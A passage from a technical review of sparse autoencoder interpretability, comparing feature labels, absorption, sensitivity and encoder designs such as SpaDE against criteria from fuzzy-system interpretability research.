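McCann expects an approximate version to hold in practice, because an expert would not have given the same label to features whose firing is unrelated. This is doubtful when the label describes an effect on the output. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for labelling features, examined one of the biography features. It fires mostly on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but it promotes "she" and "her". Another feature could promote the same words and fire on entirely different tokens. The annotators' notes also suggest that the "plural nouns" features differ from one another.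 Some notes mention algebra, others mention scientific text or several languages, and one describes a feature that fires mainly on objects in prepositional phrases.

When features with the same label fire on different texts, the proof no longer applies, and the label can get a poor detection score. Suppose a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra. A judge model given the label "plural nouns" would mark most ordinary passages as activating, so the score would be poor.

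For rarer concepts, the test usually misses the problem. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is just "the word 'stop'", and that other uses of "stop" make up one token in 1,000, a generous estimate. About 3% of random 32-token passages would contain one. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so the faulty label would cause about three errors and lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. They acknowledge in an appendix that random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a specific context. The more recent *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still scores detection by how well a judge separates activating from non-activating texts.

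McCann also predicts that optimising for detection scores will favour generic labels that fit a whole group of features, but some generic labels score badly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which a vague label about words near prepositions and articles scored 0.54, barely above chance, while a more specific label about food and leftovers scored 0.89. The pressure towards generic labels should therefore be strongest where random passages rarely fit the generic label without activating the feature.

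### The discrimination score

McCann proposes a score that tests a label directly against similar features:

1. Record which texts in a reference corpus activate each feature.
2. For the feature being tested, f, find the k features whose firing overlaps with it most (texts on which both fire, divided by texts on which either does).
3. For each of these neighbours, g, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
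4. Show a judge model the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
5. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f, and average this share over the neighbours.

With k = 8 and m = 4, each feature requires 32 pairs, which McCann estimates would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

The two pronoun features in Pythia-160M, one for "they" and one for "he" and "she", show how the score would work. If both were labelled "third-person pronouns", the judge would have no reason to prefer "they left early" to "she left early" and would be right about half the time. If the first were labelled "the word 'they'", it should score close to 1. The score combines the fuzzy-system criteria of distinguishability and cointension, since the label has to fit its own set better than it fits a neighbouring one. McCann does not use these terms.

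McCann proposes the score but does not compute it for any feature. The score is undefined when there are no pairs to draw. This happens if f and g fire on the same texts, which is the case that the proof about detection assumes, or if every text that activates g also activates f, as with a narrow set inside a broad one. The formula also counts a pair as correct only if one probability is strictly higher, so a judge that always gives both texts the same probability would score 0 rather than 0.5.

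The choice of neighbours matters more. Two "plural nouns" features that fire in different kinds of text have little overlap, so neither may be among the other's eight nearest neighbours. The score could then miss the collision it was designed to find. McCann mentions choosing neighbours by decoder direction and conjectures that the rankings would be similar, but the neighbours can differ. For example, the article and possessive features in Pythia-160M have similar decoder directions but almost never fire on the same tokens. A simple remedy, not in the paper, would be to include features with the same or nearly the same label among the neighbours.

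McCann also offers an adjustment that needs no new questions to a judge: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label. But the penalty is crude. An accurate label with a detection score of 0.95 drops to 0.475 if two features share it, and to 0.009 if 101 do. Paulo and colleagues found that randomly assigned labels typically score about 0.51, so a wrong label that no other feature has would beat an accurate label that two features share. Rewording one of the two shared labels would also remove the penalty without adding information.

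### Tests against similar features

Testing labels against similar features is older than McCann's paper. In 2024, EleutherAI used features with similar decoder directions to find counterexamples for a label, but left the results out of its main findings because the method did not properly account for features that fire together. Paulo and colleagues later suggested the same approach and cited work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish highly similar features. This is some evidence that collision also affects machine-written labels, though Paulo and colleagues give no figure.

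The documentation for EleutherAI's labelling library, *Automated Interpretability*, describes a related option called hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. They make a test stricter. Some may activate a rival feature, but the test does not identify which one.

Other recent tests of specificity also don't check whether a label fits rival features. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a judge decides whether a label is specific by looking only at examples from the feature it describes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write texts that should activate the feature strongly and texts that should activate it weakly, then measures the difference in activation. A label could do well on either test and still fit another feature equally well.

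*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) includes a test it calls discrimination, in which a judge model sees the labels of the features found in one turn of a conversation and picks the matching text from ten candidates. With features chosen by their strongest activation on any token, the judge was right 95.0% of the time. The nine wrong texts were random, and a list of labels can identify a text even if every label applies to several features.

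Exact matches are also a poor way to count collisions among machine-written labels. McCann expects automated labelling to produce at least as many collisions as people do, partly because it also yields short phrases. But in Zhang and Wang's analysis, machine-written labels averaged 22 to 24 words, compared with about three for human labels. At that length, word-for-word repeats should be rare, but paraphrases may be common. The group with the longest labels in their comparison also predicted activations worst, so greater length does not guarantee precision.

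### Shared labels within one dictionary

The main objection to McCann's figures is that they combine many dictionaries, whereas distinguishability applies within one fuzzy partition. The thermostats in two rooms can each have a set called "cold" without confusing anyone. Similarly, a reader who knows which dictionary each feature belongs to can tell apart two "plural nouns" features from different layers. A language model has many layers, each with several components, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each component. Of the 106 labels that apply to more than one feature, 60 occur in at least two layers.

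Some of these shared labels are probably correct, since *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found groups of features that the model simply passes on from one layer to the next. Labels may also contain little layer-specific information. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model that describes features kept about three quarters of its wording when researchers hid the layer number or gave it a wrong one.

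However, McCann's counts show that different layers cannot explain all the cases where features share a label. For the fifteen most common labels, the paper lists the number of sites at which each occurs, where a site is one component of one layer. "Plural nouns" is the label of 101 features at 18 sites. At most 17 of these sites can have just one such feature, so at least 84 of the features must share a site with another. The last column below applies this reasoning, which is not in the paper, to five of the labels.

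| Label | Features | Sites | Minimum sharing the label within a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 84 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 22 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 20 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| singular nouns | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Across all fifteen labels, the minimum is 239 features, a third of the 722. If McCann's site counts combine matching layers and components of the two models, the minimum falls to 142, about a fifth. It would be lower still if the counts refer to whole layers, as some of the paper's wording suggests. Features in the same dictionary therefore seem to share labels often, but these features are not a random sample. Marks and colleagues selected features that affect a few behaviours, so features for grammatical number and gender are heavily overrepresented.

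A proper count of shared labels would cover every feature in one dictionary, because a random sample would miss most of them. If a dictionary had 16,384 features and each label applied to exactly two of them, a random sample of 722 features would contain only about 16 complete pairs. About 4% of the sampled features would then appear to share a label, although all of them do in the full dictionary.

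The next step would be to compare where features with the same label fire. If they fire on the same tokens, the dictionary contains duplicates, and rewording the labels will not distinguish them. If they fire on different tokens, the sets are distinguishable and the label is too broad. If one fires only on some of the other's tokens, the narrower feature's label needs a qualifier, such as "plural nouns in algebra". McCann suggests measuring label collisions next on public collections of machine-written labels, but nobody appears to have published such a count for a whole dictionary.

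## Coverage: what a dictionary leaves out

A label can fit every passage on which a feature fires and still mislead a reader, because it gives no information about passages where the feature should have fired but didn't. Coverage is the criterion for omissions in fuzzy systems, but it can mean three things for a feature dictionary.

### Three meanings of coverage

Fuzzy coverage requires every input to belong to at least one set to some minimum degree. Reconstruction requires the decoder to rebuild the network's activations accurately. Concept coverage requires every concept of interest to have a feature that fires whenever the concept is present. Of the three, only fuzzy coverage comes from the fuzzy literature. Concept coverage is closer to recall, the share of a concept's cases that a detector finds.

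The loosest version of fuzzy coverage counts any positive activation as membership. A TopK SAE meets it almost by construction, because it selects K features on every token and fails only where none of them has a positive score.

The usual threshold of 0.5 makes the test harder. Suppose 64 features fire on each token, independently. If each has a 10% chance of reaching half its maximum, only about one token in 850 has no feature at 0.5 or above. If the chance is 1%, more than half of all tokens have none. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers set each feature's maximum. Under the strict definition, a dictionary fails if even one token is uncovered, so the share of tokens covered is more useful.

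A perfect coverage score would mean little, because a comma feature that fires at full strength covers a comma, whatever else the model represents there. Reconstruction is a stricter test, but it depends only on the sum of the active features. An SAE can reconstruct the information that a word starts with S by using one feature for most such words and other features for the rest, so that no single feature covers the concept.

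### The S feature that missed "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*. They studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct answer is never in doubt. The model Gemma 2 2B can name first letters after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs, from the public Gemma Scope collection, had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

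Most letters had one or two clear features, but no SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall: the features were usually right when they fired, but often missed cases where they should have fired. SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse.

One feature in layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the S probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A different feature fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

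Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than switching off any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from that feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They named this pattern feature absorption. The reconstruction still contains the first letter of "short", but anyone who uses the S feature to find S words will miss "short". Chanin and colleagues note that such gaps matter more for a feature meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

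Absorption can improve a dictionary's fuzzy scores even though it makes the S feature less reliable. If both features fired on "short", the narrow set would lie inside the broad one, and their possibility could be as high as 1. After absorption the two sets share no tokens, so possibility and similarity are both zero. Fewer features fire on "short", which also improves the limited-overlap score, and fuzzy coverage doesn't fall because the "short" feature fires strongly.

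Feature splitting causes readers less trouble than absorption, which leaves exceptions that nobody could guess from the label. In one layer 0 dictionary, one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase l and another on words starting with a capital L. Both are easy to name, and together they cover the letter.

### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one, where p stands for "starts with S" and c for "short". Most S words produce the activation p, while "short" produces p + c. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

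| Feature | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | p − δc | p | 1 − δ |
| "short" | c | c + δp | 1 |

The decoder then produces (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is correct for every δ. The sparsity penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, so it is lowest when δ is 1, which turns the S feature off.

In this proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than one. If its length stays at one, absorption still reduces the penalty, just as mixing colour with context does, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. Absorption is still useful under TopK, which has no penalty, because representing the word with one feature instead of two frees a place for another feature, as Jin and colleagues point out.

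An experiment with artificial data confirmed the mechanism. One concept appeared in 25% of inputs and three others in 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE learned a perfect feature for each. When one of the rarer concepts appeared only alongside the common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, which were a fifth of the inputs it should have covered.

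Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common concept varied, its feature fired at 1.00 if the concept appeared alone and at 0.22 if the rarer concept was also present. With both concepts present, the feature did not fire at all if the common concept's strength dropped to 0.75. A token can therefore be a clear case of a concept and still have a relative activation of about 0.2, because another feature supplies the rest.

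### Absorption rates and later training methods

To measure absorption on real models, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find the feature or small group of features that best identifies a letter. Another feature joins the group only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, which is also the test for splitting.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which the whole group is silent.
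3. For each of these words, estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's score for the right letter, relative to the average wrong letter.
4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest contribution has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer.

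Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. They report the rates only in graphs, but Jin and colleagues give numbers for dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows averages over five training runs, with about 100 features active per token.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Auto-interpretability score | Reconstruction score |
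|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

The reconstruction score measures how well the model's output is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Its ranges across runs overlap for OrtSAE and C²R, the penalty that Jin and colleagues propose, so the difference between the two is uncertain.

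A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the input using only its own features. The smallest dictionary therefore can't rely on a specific feature in a larger one to cover a general feature's exceptions. This probably explains the method's low absorption rate, although Jin and colleagues say that it lacks a clear theoretical explanation. They also criticize its weaker reconstruction, but the loss is small.

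C²R provably discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the team checked. The penalty has to be selective, because applying it to all pairs of features sharply reduced absorption but also significantly damaged reconstruction.

Although the absorption rate differs by a factor of five, the auto-interpretability scores are almost identical, probably because random test passages rarely contain exceptions such as "short".

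### When one feature can match a concept

The case of "short" leaves open whether a complete feature was possible. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by treating a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. The paper distinguishes three degrees of success.

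A feature detects a concept if it fires on all of the concept's inputs, ignoring exceptions of probability zero. This is perfect recall, so a feature that is always on detects every concept. A feature separates a concept if it also doesn't fire on any other data. A feature approximates a concept if the two differ by a total error of at most ε over the whole activation space, including regions that contain no data.

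In an SAE with the original activation function, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. Let C be the concept's inputs and D all the other data, and let conv stand for the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains a set. A single feature can separate C exactly when

conv(C) and conv(D) have no point in common, even if conv(D) includes its own edge.

Suppose a network stored temperature along a straight line. No single feature could separate mild from the rest, because mild lies between cold and hot, and one flat boundary can't separate it from both. Two features could do it together if one fired above 10° and the other below 30°, since only mild temperatures would activate both. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can each respond to a middle range because the counts lie along a curve, and a flat boundary can cut off a middle stretch of a curve.

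In general, a group of features that must all fire can separate C from the other data if the convex hull of C contains none of those data and no point that they approach arbitrarily closely. With enough features, such a group can approximate a concept as closely as desired if the concept is convex, ignoring differences of measure zero. A single feature can do so only if the concept nearly fills one side of a flat boundary.

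Requiring a relative activation of 0.5 moves the flat boundary without changing its direction, so these conditions remain just as strict. Grading the feature therefore can't help it fit a concept whose shape doesn't match a flat boundary.

These theorems describe which features could exist, not which ones training will find. In the proof about absorption, a complete S feature and one that omits "short" both have flat boundaries, so the geometry allows either, but the sparsity penalty favours the incomplete one.

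TopK features have more complicated boundaries, because a feature with a positive score can still be set to zero when enough other features score higher. These boundaries can help a single feature match a concept. Among ordinary SAEs, a combination of several features gave the best score for 13 of 15 concepts, which were ten image classes and five levels of review rating. When the comparison included TopK SAEs, a single TopK feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

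The same competition can also leave gaps. Zhang and colleagues re-examined the first-letter task with 36 SAEs and 168,964 tokens. In one TopK dictionary of about 4,000 features, the feature for s did not fire on 682 tokens that start with s. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead. In TopK SAEs, the first-letter feature usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features outranked it. The TopK rule, which nearly guarantees fuzzy coverage, can therefore reduce concept coverage.

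Their results also complicate the explanation based on general and specific concepts. The "st" feature also fired on "estanding", so the tokens it fires on are not a subset of the words starting with s. Almost none of the absorbing features were subsets of the features they took over from, and about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the relevant letter. Absorption in real dictionaries may often be an overlap between two of the model's own categories.

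Those categories don't quite match the letters either. The feature for s responded to something like "s near the start", and the one for b included "getBean" and "listBox". Only 5% of SAE-letter pairs had a feature that roughly matched the letter. Some apparent omissions may therefore arise because the researcher's concept differs from the model's.

### Feature sensitivity

One way around this difficulty is to take the concept from the feature's own examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it.

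For each feature, they collect 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens of text. They take the ten strongest and sample the other five at random, favouring stronger activations. Each passage has ten tokens on either side of the activating one. The language model GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and writes ten new texts with the same property. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", these would be new sentences that mention watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

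The prompt does not include a label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving the label out also prevents a bad label from making a good feature look unreliable.

Tian and colleagues tested a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the auto-interpretability score and was almost unrelated to how often a feature fires or how similar its decoder direction is to its nearest neighbour's.

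A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The check was small, and the research team did at least some of the annotation, but it suggests that most failures were due to the features rather than poor imitations.

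Some of these features may follow a narrow rule that both GPT-4.1-mini and the annotators missed. Those features would then be consistent, but a reader would still form the same wrong idea of when they fire.

Wider dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues allowed for how often features fire. It also appeared in seven types of smaller dictionary, including Matryoshka SAEs, which had the lowest absorption rate in the comparison by Jin and colleagues. At a fixed width, dictionaries with a higher L0 were more sensitive.

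The study excludes features that were too rare to provide 15 examples or that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The averages therefore describe a minority of the features in the largest dictionaries, and the excluded features could be better or worse than those tested. The test also counts any positive activation as success. Requiring a relative activation of 0.5 would be closer to fuzzy coverage, and no feature could score higher under that rule than under the current one.

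### Testing features with edited images

Researchers can test features against concepts that people have already marked in images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2.

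The first step is to match each annotated concept with up to three features, since splitting may spread a concept over several. The method picks the feature that agrees best with the annotations, sets aside the images on which that feature fires, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops early if adding a feature doesn't improve the F1 score. The group counts as active if any of its features fires. Combining features with "or" in this way catches cases that a single feature misses, whereas the groups that Zhang and colleagues study use "and" to exclude wrong ones.

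Larger dictionaries match better by chance alone because they contain more candidates. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A feature can match a concept's annotations without responding to the concept itself. In one dictionary, the feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis images, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. It changed a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, for instance, or removed an umbrella from a scene. The features matched to the added attribute should switch on, and those matched to the removed attribute should switch off:

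TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the average change in whether the matched group is active. If the groups for added attributes switched on in 60% of pairs, the groups for removed attributes switched off in 40%, and none switched in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the scene edits only remove objects.

With CLIP, matching and response often changed differently as dictionaries grew:

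| SAE type | Matching, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 features | Similar to matching | Falls at the larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Similar to matching | Rises until 2,048 |
| TopK | Rises until 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at the larger sizes |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 512 to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

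For the scenes, matching improved with dictionary size in all four types before levelling off at around 512 to 1,024 features. With DINOv2, the decline in response was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. Larger dictionaries can therefore respond worse, but do not always do so.

Overfitting may explain part of the decline for birds, because the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries became worse at reconstructing bird images outside the training set as they grew. It doesn't explain the decline for scenes, where reconstruction kept improving while three of the four dictionary types responded less well to edits. Splitting is another possible cause, because an edit in a large dictionary may activate a feature that represents a narrower version of the concept and is not among the three matched features.

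The edits are imperfect. In a second check, annotators rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Groups matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone also changed state in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it means the features are only moderately selective.

The test is still better at detecting meaningless features than some alternatives. TAPAScore dropped almost to zero for untrained SAEs, while the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* changed little when averaged over a whole dictionary, which it was not designed for.

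### A justifiable number of features

The memory-based limit of nine terms for a fuzzy partition would rule out every SAE if applied literally. Even the smallest dictionary that Klotz and colleagues trained has 128 features, but people don't need to memorise a dictionary to read it.

The results on size suggest a different reason for a limit, since individual features become less dependable in larger dictionaries. Absorption increases, sensitivity falls, and responses to edited images often weaken. However, these studies cover very different size ranges. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes based on dictionaries with at most 4,096 features, while the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries that Tian and colleagues tested have 65,000 features and an average sensitivity above 0.9. A suitable size must depend on how many concepts the data contain and how common they are.

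The fuzzy limit makes more sense for the number of features a reader must combine to recover one concept. Klotz and colleagues counted these features for the bird attributes in a TopK SAE, allowing up to 20 per attribute. Half of the attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. Klotz and colleagues consider an attribute that needs more than ten features hard to interpret and probably not properly learned, so their limit is close to the nine terms of a fuzzy partition.

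## Complementarity and limited overlap across a whole dictionary

A strong fuzzy partition has two rules that can be applied to all the features active on a token, not only those behind one concept. Each item's degrees of membership add up to one, and few sets apply to the same item. Ordinary SAEs don't follow the first rule, but in *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built an SAE that does.

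### Sparsemax and the distance-based encoder

Their SAE is called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, which is a learned point in the space of activations. The closer an input x lies to the prototype, the higher the feature's score:

vᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

A step called sparsemax then turns the scores into activations:

zᵢ = max(0, vᵢ − t)

Here λ is a learned positive number. For each input, the threshold t takes the value that makes the activations add up to one.

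Suppose three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.8 from an input. With λ = 1, the threshold is −0.9. The first two features get activations of 0.7 and 0.3, and the third gets 0 because its score is below the threshold.

| λ | Scores | Threshold | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.05, −0.15, −0.45 | −0.55 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.2, −0.6, −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| 3 | −0.6, −1.8, −5.4 | −1.6 | 1, 0, 0 |

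A larger λ leaves fewer features on, but the number can still vary between inputs, unlike in a TopK SAE.

On a single scale, these formulas can produce a strong fuzzy partition. With prototypes at 0, 20 and 40 °C and λ = 1/400, the activations are the triangular sets for cold, mild and hot in the earlier temperature example. Doubling λ gives its trapezoids. Hindupur and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their encoder.

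Under the sum-to-one rule, the original sparsity penalty on the sum of activations also has no effect, because that sum is always one. SpaDE instead uses a penalty that weights each activation by the squared distance between the input and that activation's prototype, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

### Concepts that other encoders miss

The flat boundaries of original and JumpReLU features limit which concepts they can single out. TopK features are more flexible, but they work best when concepts lie in different directions from the origin. Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data with six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60° apart. Three clusters were at distance 1 from the centre and three at distance 3.

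The far clusters form a triangle with the near ones inside it. Any straight cut that puts a near cluster on the active side therefore puts at least one far cluster there too. The best features of the original and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 for a far cluster but no higher than 0.5 for a near one. TopK did rather poorly on both, while SpaDE's best feature for each scored 1.

A second test used five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three SAEs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster, and SpaDE matched the number of dimensions almost exactly at one setting. Real concepts may also differ in how many dimensions they need. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, suggests that truth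 may need only one, while a role-playing narrative may need many.

This flexibility makes it harder to read the activations as degrees, because complementarity supports coverage only when few features are active. In the temperature partition, at most two sets overlap, so complementarity guarantees that one of them has a degree of at least 0.5. If the degrees of 62 features sum to one, they average 0.016, and quite possibly none of them reaches the coverage threshold.

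SpaDE also did well on real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, its best features identified parts of speech perfectly, and it was the only one of the four SAEs in which no features co-fired across different parts of speech. The comparison favoured the other three, because their settings were chosen by a search while SpaDE's were carried over from the artificial clusters. On photographs from ten classes, passed through the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most monosemantic features for every class. Some of its features still co-fired across classes, but only in particular pairs, whereas such co-firing was widespread in the other three.

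These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the sum-to-one rule, because SpaDE also replaces the usual weighted sums with distances. Hindupur and colleagues argue that both changes help, because competition makes each feature's boundary depend on the other features and distances let that boundary depend on magnitude. They also warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised features. In the six-cluster test, its activations split one cluster into two groups.

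### A word that is French, legal and plural

The word "contrats" (contracts) is French, legal and plural. An ordinary SAE could represent it with three features at relative activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 1, for a total of 2.7. These properties don't exclude one another, so there is no reason for their degrees to add up to one.

If the degrees had to sum to one, the three features for "contrats" might each get one third. "Maisons" (houses) is French and plural but not legal, so its two features might each get one half. "Contrats" would then count as less French than "maisons" only because it is also a legal term. The degrees would measure each property's share of the description instead of how well the property applies. Zhang and Wang's dominance score is designed to measure such a share, but it leaves the activations unchanged.

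A dictionary could avoid the competition by having a separate feature for every combination of properties, such as "French legal plural". With 20 independent yes/no properties, this could require up to 2²⁰, or about a million, features, instead of 20 whose contributions are added together. Alternatively, the dictionary could include a blank feature that takes up the remainder. French could then always get one twentieth when it applies, and the blank feature's share would shrink as more properties apply. But a perfectly French word would have a degree of only 0.05. Dividing each feature by its maximum would fix this, but the degrees would no longer add up to one.

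The tests of SpaDE could not reveal this problem because each artificial point belongs to one cluster, each word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each photograph has one class label. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and that different patterns of co-firing may suit overlapping concepts.

Fuzzy systems don't require complementarity across unrelated variables either. *Selection of rules by orthogonal transformations and genetic algorithms* (Rey, Galende and colleagues, 2013) has a table of interpretability criteria that lists complementarity under the fuzzy partition, which covers one variable, and the number of rules fired at the same time under the rule base. If a system has strong partitions for temperature, humidity and wind speed, its membership degrees add up to three on every input, one for each variable. Requiring a total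 of one across a whole dictionary is therefore stricter than the original criterion.

The complementarity rule still makes sense within a group of alternatives, such as features for the language of a word or for successive ranges of one quantity. But the group's total should be near one only on inputs where the group applies. Most tokens don't mention a temperature, for example, and on those all the temperature features should be off. A total slightly above one can also be correct because of the model's geometry, as with the character counts.

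For the whole dictionary, the unnormalised sum of relative activations is more informative than L0. L0 counts every active feature as one, whereas the sum counts a feature at a tenth of its maximum as 0.1. Two tokens might each activate 64 features but have sums of 3 and 20, because the first has many weak activations and the second has several features close to their maximum. A very low sum could also flag an input that no feature fits well. However, near-duplicate features would inflate the sum, and a single unusually large activation would raise a feature's maximum and so reduce its contribution on other inputs.

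Normalising the activations discards this warning, because an input far from every prototype can get the same degrees as one close by. If the input in the three-prototype example moves perpendicular to the plane of the prototypes until every squared distance has grown by 10, the scores with λ = 1 become −10.2, −10.6 and −11.8, but the activations are still 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

### L0 and the number of rules that fire

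The closest fuzzy counterpart of L0 is an index for rules, because a feature's encoder and decoder resemble the two parts of a fuzzy rule. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* uses such an index, Average Fired Rules, to estimate how easy a rule base is to understand. L0 counts every feature with an activation above zero, and Average Fired Rules does the same for rules.

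Many rules can fire at once even when overlap within each variable is limited. In Hüllermeier's example of ten variables and 59,049 rules, two terms of each variable can apply at once, so up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules can fire on the same input.

The strength of the active rules matters too. Alonso and colleagues' locality criterion requires each rule to have a region where it mainly determines the system's behaviour. Forty active features are easier to follow if one of them provides most of the reconstruction than if all contribute equally, but L0 is 40 in both cases.

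Researchers in fuzzy systems also examine which rules fire together. *Fingrams* presents a type of network diagram for this purpose, whose name is short for fuzzy inference-grams. Pancho, Alonso and colleagues, in *Interpretability analysis of fuzzy association rules supported by fingrams*, describe how to make one:

1. Run a dataset through the rules and compute a co-firing score for every pair. A score of zero means that no example fires both rules.
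2. Remove the weaker connections with a network-simplifying algorithm, keeping the backbone.
3. Let a layout algorithm position the rules as nodes and the connections as edges.
4. Inspect the network for dense clusters and isolated groups.

A dense cluster contains rules that may be worth merging, while an isolated group covers examples that no rule outside it covers. In one study, 28 people rated how feminine 23 chairs looked. An algorithm extracted 31 rules from the women's ratings, and in the fingram these formed two groups, one for high femininity and one for low. Two of the rules fired on the same chairs to the same degree, although one required the distance between the legs to be "very low" and the other only "low".

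For this diagram, Pancho and colleagues devised a co-firing score that depends on direction. If gᵢ(x) is the degree to which rule i fires on example x, then

mᵢⱼ = 1 − Σ |gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x)| / Σ gᵢ(x)

where both sums run over the examples that fire rule i. The score could be useful for features, with relative activation in place of g. Suppose a narrow feature fires fully on 50 tokens and a broad one fires fully on those and 950 others. The score is 1 from narrow to broad and 0.05 from broad to narrow, so it shows which one contains the other. But it can be far below zero if feature i fires weakly where feature j fires strongly, which could easily happen in an SAE. The number of pairs is another obstacle, since 31 rules make only 465, while a feature dictionary can have many millions.

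### Overlap between firing sets

A feature's firing set is the set of tokens on which it fires. The Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure applied earlier to the determiner pair, is the size of the intersection of two firing sets divided by the size of their union.

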